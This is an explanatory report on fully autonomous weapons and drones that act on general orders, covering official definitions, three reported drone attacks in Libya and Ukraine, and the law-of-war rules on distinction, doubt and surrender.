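# Fully Autonomous Weapons and Military Drones That Act on General Orders

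## What counts as a fully autonomous weapon, and what a general order is

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have had weapons of roughly this kind for decades. The best known is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships from missiles and aircraft. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. During an engagement, it searches for targets, tracks them, fires and checks the result without input from its operator. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that such weapons have mostly fought missiles and aircraft in places with hardly any civilians. Machine learning and better sensors are now extending their use to other targets and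 places.

Much of the argument about where autonomous weapons will lead depends on two claims. The first is that drones cannot yet reliably tell combatants from noncombatants, meaning people it is unlawful to attack: civilians taking no part in the fighting, medics, and fighters who are wounded, captured or surrendering. The second is that drones and robots will plan and carry out whole operations from a general order such as "keep this road closed tonight". Both claims use terms that governments, lawyers and engineers define differently, so two people can agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons exist.

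### Three definitions

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons as those meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

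The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the humanitarian body that watches over the laws of war, uses nearly the same words, describing weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage one or more targets with no further human involvement. Sari recounts that in 2015 the ICRC took selecting to cover searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking to cover everything from interception to destruction. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) treats this kind of definition as the predominant view, but Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means.

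The newest wording comes from United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a working characterization. Under paragraph 25 of the group's report, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of "one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, and without "intervention by a human being operating the system".

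Sari analysed that sentence in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the law blog EJIL: Talk!, starting with the phrase "operating together". The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, had required a "functionally integrated" combination, which on Sari's reading limited the system to parts that the weapon needs in order to work. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the system under that wording. "Operating together" covers a looser group of parts. In a network, one drone may spot a vehicle, a server may classify it and another drone may strike it. An hour later, different machines may be doing each job, so nobody can say in advance which machines make up the weapon. The group's chair held that the new words mean the same as the old ones, but Sari doubts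 this.

Sari also worries about the word "capable". If it is read literally, a sensor becomes part of an autonomous weapon because it could supply data to one. A state might then have to give that sensor the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires for new weapons. Sari calls this a consequence that states may not have intended, rather than a flaw. The chair insisted on the word. In an unofficial United Nations transcript of 4 September, produced by speech-recognition software, he said that neither a weapon's design purpose nor its primary function matters. States had considered proposals to make them matter but had not adopted them. A gun built to shoot down missiles therefore counts if it can also kill a pilot.

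Paragraph 25 then makes an exception that depends on how people use a weapon rather than what it can do. A system falls outside the characterization when the personnel planning or carrying out an attack themselves determine the specific target or specific group of targets. If they fix only a set of potential targets, or the characteristics of such targets, the characterization still applies. The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records states arguing over this on 31 August. Bangladesh feared that a machine could pick out individuals within a "specific group" and preferred "a group of specific targets". Ireland saw a loophole that grows as a weapon operates longer and travels farther, because the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable.

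The chair responded by recording an understanding that a specific group is one that personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A system still falls within the definition if it is given a category or class and determines what to strike within it. This addresses Bangladesh's concern better than Ireland's, since it sets no limit on time or distance.

The three texts agree on the core definition but differ on details. Only the UN wording requires that the weapon be able to kill, so an interceptor that could only destroy unmanned drones would satisfy the American and Red Cross wording but probably not the UN one. A weapon that can kill still meets the UN requirement when an attack kills nobody, because the requirement is about what the system is capable of.

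All three leave out decision-support software, which recommends targets to a person who then decides. One example is Habsora, an Israeli system that reportedly cross-references phone, image and location data to suggest targets. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, noted the same exclusion in an earlier UN draft. If Sari is right about networks, though, such software would presumably become part of an autonomous weapon once somebody connected it to an armed drone and no longer had a person make the decision.

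Many delegations said in 2025 that a broad definition of this kind leaves open which of the weapons it covers states will prohibit, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a campaigners' bulletin. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the broad wording and calls for a ban on a narrower category, autonomous weapons that target people.

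### Automatic, autonomous and AI-based

Engineers usually call a machine "automatic" if it gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger, and "autonomous" if it can cope with circumstances its makers did not list. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in their literature review *Trust or Bust*, define an autonomous system as one that adjusts its actions to what it learns about its surroundings. O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, goes further and treats AI as the distinctive feature of these weapons, arguing that a learning algorithm could override any limits in the original programming.

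None of the three official wordings mentions AI, and that seems right. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that hunts radars, picks its own target with nobody confirming the choice, but it does so by comparing the signals it receives with a stored library, which does not require machine learning. Project Maven, a US programme, uses deep learning to find objects in drone video and satellite images, but it does not attack them. AI expands the range of things a weapon can look for, from a radar pulse to the appearance of a truck or a person. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, has a mode in which it learns the characteristics of target types before a strike, rather than in flight, and then matches what its camera sees against them.

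A separate vocabulary describes the person's part. Meslin, Ten Thij and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of AI and Robotics in Armed Conflicts*, give the usual account:

- With a human *in* the loop, the machine proposes a target and waits until somebody presses a button.
- With a human *on* the loop, the machine attacks unless somebody stops it within a set time.
- With a human *out of* the loop, the machine takes the criteria that people gave it, and after launch nobody confirms anything.

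"On the loop" is the least clear of these terms, because how much control a supervisor has depends on the circumstances. A supervisor with a clear picture, half a minute to think and one drone to watch can act as a real check, but not with only one second to decide, a jammed radio link or two hundred drones to watch. It therefore makes more sense to apply "fully autonomous" to a use of a weapon than to the weapon itself. A use is fully autonomous if no person approves the target and nobody can rely on a person to stop the attack. The same ship's gun may be fully autonomous one day and not the next, depending on the mode its crew has chosen, although the official definitions class it as an autonomous weapon on both days.

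### Where five weapons fall

States don't count landmines as autonomous weapons, though a literal reader might, since a mine kills without an operator. They exclude mines partly because a CCW protocol already governs them, describing a mine as a munition that explodes at the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. Sari adds a reason of principle, which is that a mine typically applies no criteria and doesn't choose between possible targets. It only reacts, so it is automatic rather than autonomous.

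The Phalanx meets the American and Red Cross definitions. It also meets the UN definition, as the chair reads it, because it can fire at aircraft with people in them. Britain, however, held in 2018 that such a gun detects targets using parameters set by its controller, but cannot both detect and select a target by its own reasoning. Whether the Phalanx counts as fully autonomous therefore depends largely on what "select" is taken to mean.

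The Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and destroys itself in the attack. Its users can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It listens for radar emissions, compares them with its library of hostile air-defence signals and dives at the source if they match, but breaks off if the radar goes silent. The Harpy meets all three definitions. An anti-radiation missile fired at one known radar falls outside them, although it homes on the same kind of signal.

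With terminal guidance, the pilot of a small attack drone picks out a truck on the video feed and locks on to it, and software steers the last seconds of the flight even if jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person has chosen the target, the drone is semi-autonomous in American terms and outside the UN characterization. But little separates it from a drone that selects its own targets. Sari observes that a homing missile begins to select once its release settings are widened so that the seeker may take any member of a class within a search area. On a drone, a software update could make that change. If the software already has the ability but the pilot leaves it switched off, the word "capable" in paragraph 25 suggests that the UN characterization covers the drone, while the exception for specific targets suggests that it does not.

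Like the Harpy, a drone told to search an area ("attack any tank inside this square before six o'clock") meets all three definitions. But while the Harpy looks for a signal that its makers could record and store, the searching drone has to recognise a tank by its appearance, in whatever light and from whatever angle it encounters one.

### From a named target to "take the village"

The weapon is only half of the matter. One and the same drone, or group of drones, might receive any of the orders below.

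| The order | What it fixes | What it leaves to whoever receives it |
|---|---|---|
| "Destroy the tank at the north end of the bridge" | The object to attack | Route, timing, angle of attack |
| "Destroy any tank in this valley between four and six" | The type of target, the area, the hours | Which objects are tanks, which to hit first, whether a given tank is still a lawful target |
| "Keep this road closed tonight" | The result, the place, the duration | Which vehicles or people threaten the result, whether to block, warn or shoot, how much force is enough |
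| "Take the village" | The aim of an operation | Which positions to attack and in what sequence, with what forces, how much danger to residents to accept, when the job is done |

The orders about the road and the village are general orders. They state the result wanted, usually with some limits, and leave targets and methods to the recipient. (Soldiers also use "general order" to mean a standing regulation.) Human subordinates routinely work from such orders. Commanders commonly add a statement of intent, a few lines on the operation's purpose and desired end, so that a lieutenant whose plan has collapsed can still do something useful. The lieutenant on the road also relies on unwritten knowledge, such as that an ambulance may need to pass, or that a bus full of families is not an assault even if it ignores the barrier.

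The order about tanks in the valley is different because it comes with a test for what counts as a target. *Target profiles* (2020), by the campaign group Article 36, uses "target profile" for the set of conditions under which a system will apply force, and points out that any system that finds and strikes its own targets must have one. People write the profile for tanks, choosing which features count and how certain the match must be. Nobody has written one for the order about the road. A sensor cannot detect "anything that might reopen the road", so the recipient has to work out its own profile before it can attack anything.

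The legal duty to verify a target makes the difference clearer. In *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a short piece for the Lieber Institute at West Point, Sari divides this duty into four jobs: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding what the object is in law, and confirming that this particular object is the one to attack. When an officer names the tank at the bridge, people can finish all four before launch. With the Harpy, people have already done the legal part by classifying active hostile radars as military objectives, and the weapon does the rest. If we extend the scheme one step further than Sari does, the road order hands over the legal part as well. Nobody has settled in advance, even by category, whether the van coming up the road is bringing ammunition or taking a family away.

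The standard definitions do not capture this step. They distinguish only between a weapon sent to attack a particular tank and one that may attack any tank in the valley. A weapon that hunts radars within a set area and a swarm ordered to take a village therefore both count as systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. That may be good enough for a diplomat deciding which weapons a treaty should cover. But it is a poor measure of how much control people have handed over, because the larger step arguably comes when they stop specifying what the weapon may attack.

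In the 2010s, British military doctrine on unmanned aircraft drew the line there, reserving "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent and act to bring about a desired state of affairs. This definition fits the village order well, but it excludes the Harpy, which makes it a bad basis for regulating the weapons that armies already own.

Sari reports a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own target sets, and he thinks it unrealistic for now that a deployed weapon would run the entire selection process by itself. He gives two reasons. First, even headquarters automate separate tasks and not the whole chain, and parts of that chain depend on judgements about context and sources that are hard to automate. Second, a weapon in the field has far less computing power and information than a headquarters. The second reason holds for a lone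 drone, but it is much weaker for a network of drones that carry out plans made by a computer at headquarters, an arrangement that Sari's own reading of paragraph 25 covers. How realistic it is to give machines general orders therefore depends a good deal on what the planning software can do.

An order's limits in time and area can matter as much as its goal. Ireland's point about time and distance applies to orders as much as to weapons. An order to attack "any tank in this province this month" may leave more room for disaster than "keep this footbridge closed for ten minutes".

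### Three rules, and the people who write about them

Whatever the order, the attacker must obey three rules of the law of war. Distinction requires directing attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to check that a target is lawful.

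People who write about autonomous weapons accept different kinds of evidence. Lawyers use treaties, military manuals, court judgments and what states say in meetings. Sari, for example, bases his account of verification on Danish, Norwegian and American manuals and an appeal judgment in the Karadžić war-crimes case. Philosophers argue from principles and invented cases, and a good hypothetical counterexample can be enough to defeat a position. Engineers want error rates, simulations and reliability models. Security scholars use past wars, doctrine and opinion surveys. Campaigners and humanitarian organisations cite the harm that earlier weapons did, as the ICRC does when it warns that armed groups may acquire and misuse weapons designed to target people.

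Two systematic reviews, which search databases by fixed rules and count what they find, give an idea of the balance of views. Meslin and colleagues found 162 articles and could obtain 70 from 2012 to 2022 and 44 from 2022 to February 2024. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the common view in these papers was that defensive guns like the Phalanx existed but lethal autonomous weapons did not. Later papers counted loitering munitions as lethal autonomous weapons already in use. Part of this shift must come from a change in definition, since the Harpy, a loitering munition, is much older than the invasion. Of the 44 later papers, only eight mentioned the war in Ukraine and seven the war between Israel and Hamas.

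Cools and Maathuis started with 10,354 studies from 2013 to 2023, cut them to 629 by reading abstracts, and analysed 45 in depth. They label 26 of the 45 as position papers and seven as proposing a method, framework or model. Three are surveys, including one on American attitudes to autonomous weapons. Judging by the aims they list, none of the 45 studies set out to measure how often a weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter.

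## Drones reported to have chosen their own targets in combat

Three attacks since 2020 have produced headlines about a fully autonomous drone killing people for the first time. One took place in Libya in 2020, one near the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut around 2024, and one in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Ukraine is also testing such drones in Crimea, but nobody has reported any deaths from those tests. Unlike the radar-hunting Harpy, the drones in all of these cases reportedly recognise targets with a camera. The evidence for these cases varies widely in quality.

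### Libya, 2020

In March 2020, forces loyal to Libya's UN-recognised government broke out of Tripoli and drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. Turkey had supplied the government forces with advanced weapons. The Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2, a quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. An operator can fly it manually, or it can steer itself using machine vision.

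A year later, the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) said that during the offensive, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to be able to attack without a data connection to an operator. Rešlová reprints the relevant paragraphs in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook.

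This statement describes what the weapons could do. The passage doesn't describe any particular attack in which a Kargu-2 picked its own target, and the word "or" leaves open whether autonomous weapons or ordinary piloted drones attacked the convoys. The passage also doesn't attribute any deaths to the Kargu-2, as The Independent noted at the time. Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "significant casualties" in the next paragraph. It most naturally refers to the Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems mentioned just before it, but James Vincent, writing for The Verge, took it to mean Haftar's troops.

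The physical evidence is thin. Remnants of a Kargu-2 were found in Libya, according to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, but it was unclear who had deployed it. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told The Verge that the panel's report "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical. He accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that long-range missiles and howitzers were firing in the same battle, so it's hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Wreckage can't show whether the drone was operating autonomously because, as Kallenborn said, a Kargu-2 looks the same either way. The Libyan case establishes only that a weapon advertised as able to find its own targets was present on a battlefield.

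### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

The only source for the second case is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. New Scientist reported his account on 10 June 2026, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises the story. According to the news site SOFX, he was speaking at a press event that Ukraine's embassy held in London.

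Kokhanovskyy described a single test with ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported that the drones flew a programmed route of three to five kilometres in about ten minutes. They then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which an AI model searched for targets. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), nobody had a connection to the drones or could see their video. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

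So the only observation is what those pilots saw afterwards. They inferred that the ten drones had killed the soldiers and burned the trucks, which is plausible, but other weapons on an active front could have done the same. Kokhanovskyy seems to have offered no footage, unit or exact date. The year is also a little uncertain. Most accounts put the test around mid-2024, but SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which would fit 2023 better.

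Reports also became more certain as the story spread. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) changed "a couple" to two soldiers and wrote that the manufacturer had "confirmed" the deaths, though it added "if true". The headline of Wilkins's *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* left out that caution. Yet in August, *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, described Kokhanovskyy's statements as the only evidence to date. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably won't, according to Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

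Kokhanovskyy sells drones, and a story like this one advertises what they can do. Officials at the London event also said that the government was already talking to defence companies about loosening its restrictions on autonomous attacks. But a supplier takes a risk by describing an operation that Ukraine's official rules forbid. The account is also technically plausible, since Mako notes that Ukrainian drones now fairly commonly fly without a constant live link. The claim is credible, but nobody has corroborated it.

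It is also unclear why the test was not repeated. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop is more effective militarily. That's possible, but the official ban would explain the lack of further tests just as well.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

There is more evidence for the Russian case. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, based on interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the specialists who examined the wreckage.

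The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had sent the drone to a particular gas station and that its software selected a target by itself in the final stretch. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it never reached one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and detonated near people sheltering below.

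Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. She had previously told Nover that her contacts at the front said "we're so far from real killer robots" (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). Other writers were more guarded in August and September. Ruberry (2026) attributed the claim to what experts "believe", although the headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, was unqualified. Dubow (2026) wrote in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that it "may be" Russia's first such case.

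Whether to call the drone "fully autonomous" depends partly on what counts as the target. If the target was the gas station, Russian operators chose it, and the software picked only the point to hit. The drone might then be semi-autonomous under the American definition, and the UN exception for targets that personnel have determined themselves might apply. But if the target was whichever tank the camera found, the software selected it. Either way, apparently nobody could have called off the attack.

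### What investigators can infer from wreckage

The investigators in Zaporizhzhia relied on what they found afterwards and what air-defence crews had detected, as they did not see the drone make a choice. Meduza, a Russian news site in exile, lists most of the clues in its summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026). Each clue has at least one explanation that does not involve the drone choosing its own target.

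| Clue | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for talking to an operator | No pilot steered the drone by radio | A fixed route to fixed coordinates, or a pilot steering through an optical cable |
| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | No pilot was watching live video by radio | Receivers missed a weak or brief signal |
| A camera and a small Nvidia computer | The drone could analyse images in flight | The computer only handled navigation |
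| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could keep to its programmed course by sight | The images have no bearing on target selection |
| Code listing kinds of object | Developers meant the drone to recognise and attack those objects | That part of the software was not running on this flight |

The missing antenna and the radio silence together make a human pilot unlikely. They don't show that software selected the target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would leave the same traces. The computer adds less evidence than the headlines about Nvidia suggest. It is a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars, and Ukrainian military intelligence reported the same model in a new Russian cruise missile in August. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, but that doesn't establish what the hardware was doing.

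Almost all the evidence therefore comes from the code. Investigators could read it because the module was not encrypted, and they say it showed which categories of object the drone had been trained to attack. For now, outsiders have to rely on the Ukrainian specialists' account. Meduza also points out that officials showed the reporters two other wrecked drones with Nvidia modules inside, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

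Bondar made a more modest claim in Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, a Norwegian agency report, calling the chips the best evidence that Russia is *experimenting* with AI. That seems about right. It is very likely that no pilot was flying the Molniya, and fairly likely that its software could select objects to attack. It is unknown whether the software had already selected a tank when the drone hit the wall.

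Other wrecks were similar. Five days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya that had hit its target with no antennas, just a camera and a computer. He had seen similar technology before on a Russian drone called the V2U, according to Infox.ru's *Российский дрон «Молния» осуществил атаку без пилота* (2026). Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia since May. Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026) reported that Beskrestnov said again in September that these drones search for and hit targets by themselves. Such follow-up reports mostly repeated the claim rather than testing it, and no other documented killing seems to have come to light by early December.

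It was easier to tell whether the Molniya chose its own target than whether the Kargu-2 did, because a drone without an antenna cannot be controlled by radio. Mako worries that drones without a data link will leave little forensic evidence, because there are no operator logs or video feeds to examine. The Zaporizhzhia wreckage suggests that this is only partly true, since investigators can learn more about how a drone selects targets from an intact, readable computer than from a radio receiver. But this depends on the attacker being careless, and encrypting the computer's data would make most of it unreadable.

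### Tests in Crimea, and the drones in everyday use

Mykhailo Fedorov told The New York Times in July 2026, the month President Zelensky dismissed him as defence minister, that Ukrainian forces were also testing AI systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. According to Meduza, which relays the remark, nobody had reported deaths from those attacks by late August. No wreckage or footage has been published, and it isn't clear which drones Fedorov meant or whether their targets were people, vehicles or something else.

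It's also unclear how the tests fit Ukraine's rules. UNITED24 Media describes a defence ministry rule that prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, only on autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, which might allow an unsupervised attack on a radar or a parked aircraft. In the same interview, Fedorov spoke of independent attack as the next stage of military development (NV, *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*), so he presumably saw the Crimean work as a trial rather than regular practice. He has since launched "Army of Robots", an initiative announced on 26 September and meant to replace people on the battlefield (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*).

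Until this summer, according to Meduza, armies had used machine vision at scale only for terminal guidance, after a pilot had picked the target. The benefits of this use are easier to see. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation, which removes the need for constant manual control, makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. It also found that the range at which drones can recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat and two kilometres in ideal conditions.

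Buyers are now choosing between competing terminal guidance products. Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed technology cluster, tested terminal guidance from seven manufacturers against moving ground targets and recommended six of them for purchase, according to Шподарева (2026), *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі*. The headline means "AI drones find and destroy targets themselves", which would describe the Molniya equally well, so it's worth checking who picked the target in any report of an "AI drone".

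Kokhanovskyy's test used ten drones, while a Pentagon official quoted by NV expects Ukraine to build six to seven million small attack drones in 2026. Most of these may not have terminal guidance yet, but Fedorov's ministry wanted machine vision and AI on "100%" of frontline drones, according to Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*.

With terminal guidance, a person still judges the target, but that judgement can be out of date by the time the drone hits. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes about 11 seconds to cover 300 metres and 36 seconds to cover a kilometre. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't react if a family walks up to a targeted truck during that time. Locking on from farther away makes the drone harder to stop by jamming, but it also lengthens the time when nobody may be checking the target.

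### Who decided which people were safe to attack

None of the published accounts describes a drone checking whether a person was a soldier or a civilian. Wilkins quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of the Ukrainian test that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". The software must have been able to tell people and vehicles from trees and rubble, but it apparently had no category for people it should spare. The planners dealt with the distinction between soldiers and civilians in advance, by choosing an area they assumed held only Russian soldiers.

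This can work well where there are no civilians. But it fails if a resident has stayed behind, and even an area with no residents may hold medics, wounded soldiers or soldiers trying to surrender. A drone that attacks everything it sees would attack them too, and without a video link, probably nobody would find out.

In Zaporizhzhia, the drone's software was searching for propane tanks. Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii died because they were standing near a wall that the drone failed to avoid, not because the software mistook them for soldiers or propane tanks. A more accurate classifier would not have saved them if it recognized only propane tanks. To protect bystanders, the software would have had to detect people near the drone's path and steer away from them, and no published account mentions such a feature.

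A human pilot might have seen the building in time, or might have hit it anyway. Piloted drones crash too, and some pilots do not care who is below. People, not software, also decided to send explosive drones at a gas station in a city, where a miss of a few metres could kill somebody. These cases therefore provide very little evidence about how accurately machines recognise combatants, which has to be measured in tests. They do suggest that armed forces will use self-targeting drones before machines can recognise combatants accurately, by marking an area on a map or naming a type of object to attack without accounting for the people nearby.

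## Whom the laws of war require an attacker to spare

The people in an area determine whether an armed force may mark it on a map and let drones attack everyone there. Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, including the basic duty of distinction in Article 48. The central rules also bind states that never joined the protocol, because they are part of customary law.

### Status and conduct

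Combatants are lawful targets because of their status, whatever they are doing, so an attacker may shoot a sleeping soldier. Medics and chaplains belong to the armed forces, but attacking them is unlawful. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) summarises the protocol's definition of civilians as all other people.

Civilians lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, but only for as long as they do so. Firing at troops plainly counts. The philosopher Nathan Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* lists other activities that can count although they hardly look like fighting, such as keeping lookout, directing mortar fire by mobile phone, or carrying supplies to a combat unit. Sometimes the purpose of an act decides whether it counts. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals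 weapons from a military base. The theft would look the same on camera whatever his purpose, but he keeps his protection if he steals for his own profit, whereas soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is doing it to help the enemy.

Article 41 protects fighters who are out of the fight because they have been captured, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape, so a wounded soldier who keeps shooting can still be attacked. The article covers anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so an attacker can't avoid the duty by failing to look. Article 40 separately forbids denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors.

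If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. States disagree about how much doubt is enough. Sari collects their answers, along with that of the 1987 Red Cross commentary on the protocol:

| Source | When the attacker must hold back |
|---|---|
| Red Cross commentary | Even slight doubt calls for more information |
| France and Spain | Without "reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful |
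| Norway | Unless the target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| United Kingdom | If there is "substantial doubt" |
| United States | Without an honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation |

Taken by itself, the Norwegian wording would allow an attack on somebody with a 49% chance of being a civilian. Sari thinks looking for one fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty required depends on what the attack would achieve and how much harm a misidentification would do. That seems reasonable for a human commander, but targeting software needs a threshold for when to fire, and the engineer who sets it will find hardly any numbers in the law.

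### A farmer, a child, a soldier and a medic

A camera can detect a uniform or a red cross on an armband. It is less useful for judging people's conduct and intentions, or when their appearance is misleading.

In a civil war or a failed state, civilians may need to carry guns, so a farmer crossing a field with a rifle on his back isn't a fighter just because he is armed. An attacker who knows nothing else about him must leave him alone until he takes a direct part in the fighting. But if he regularly fights for an organised armed group, the attacker may shoot him even while he is only crossing the field. An image of him would not show whether he belongs to such a group. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, imagined software that classifies every human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a gun's radar reflection as an enemy soldier. That could work on a front line with no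 civilians, but in the farmer's district it would classify armed civilians as enemy soldiers.

A child who points a toy gun at a patrol is a civilian doing nothing hostile, however real the toy looks. A soldier who kills the child has not necessarily broken the law, even though the child was a protected person. Under the Rendulic rule, which comes from one of the Nuremberg trials, soldiers and commanders are judged by what they could reasonably have known when they acted, and this soldier may have had one second to decide in a dark alley. A commander who launches a drone known to mistake toys for rifles has a weaker defense, because the commander had time to think and could have foreseen the mistake.

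A soldier out of uniform remains a combatant, and an attacker who knows he is a soldier may shoot him. Under the protocol, fighters must distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack, and those who cannot do so must at least carry their weapons openly. If they ignore this, software that looks for uniforms will miss them, which helps the enemy but harms no civilian. Civilians are at risk if developers then add looser cues such as age, sex or location. According to the American law-of-war manual, which Sari cites, being a male of military age is not enough to justify an attack. Vehicles pose the same problem. Wood points out that both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and mount assaults.

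A medic wears the enemy's uniform and stands among enemy soldiers, but an attacker must spare her. Software that matches clothing will classify her as a target unless it also recognises her armband or what she is doing, and a drone diving at dusk may not get a clear view of either. If she is bending over an unconscious soldier, the attacker must spare him too.

### Surrendering to a drone

A soldier who surrenders goes from lawful target to protected person within seconds. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, chose surrender as a test because it remains a problem even for a machine that can tell soldiers from civilians. His argument is ethical rather than legal. Surrender spares the people who give up and those on the winning side who would have died if the fighting had continued.

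Sparrow sees no reason in principle why a robot could not recognise surrender, but he expects two difficulties. The first is perception, because it is harder to tell that soldiers have dropped their weapons, left cover and raised their hands than to detect soldiers at all. His remarks on computer vision are more than a decade old, and the technology has improved a great deal since. The second is context, and here his argument is less dated. There is no single agreed signal of surrender. The ICRC notes that Belgium, Cameroon and France take a white flag to mean surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier putting a rifle down can look much like one about to shoulder it. Wounded people may lie still, crawl towards enemy lines or wave their arms in pain.

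Wood replies that critics ask for too much. The protocol protects a soldier who *clearly* expresses an intention to surrender, so nobody has to guess at hidden intentions. Wood thinks machines can already reliably recognise standard gestures such as raised hands. He cites reports that some South Korean sentry guns can demand surrender and recognise several signs of it. But a fixed gun on a guarded border is an easier case, because hardly anyone should be there and the gun can warn them and wait. A small attack drone that covers its last 300 metres in 11 seconds gives a soldier little time to notice it, drop a rifle and stand up.

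Wood also argues that the duty depends on what an attacker can see. Infantry clearing a trench can often tell that a man is dying, but the crew of a fast jet can't, so the law doesn't require them to. For drones, this oddly means that an attacker with a worse camera has to notice less. Wood partly guards against this by insisting that a weapon's limits restrict where commanders may use it and do not excuse them. The ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot justify skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a piloted drone was available and its pilot would have seen a person's raised hands, the attacker may have had to use the piloted drone.

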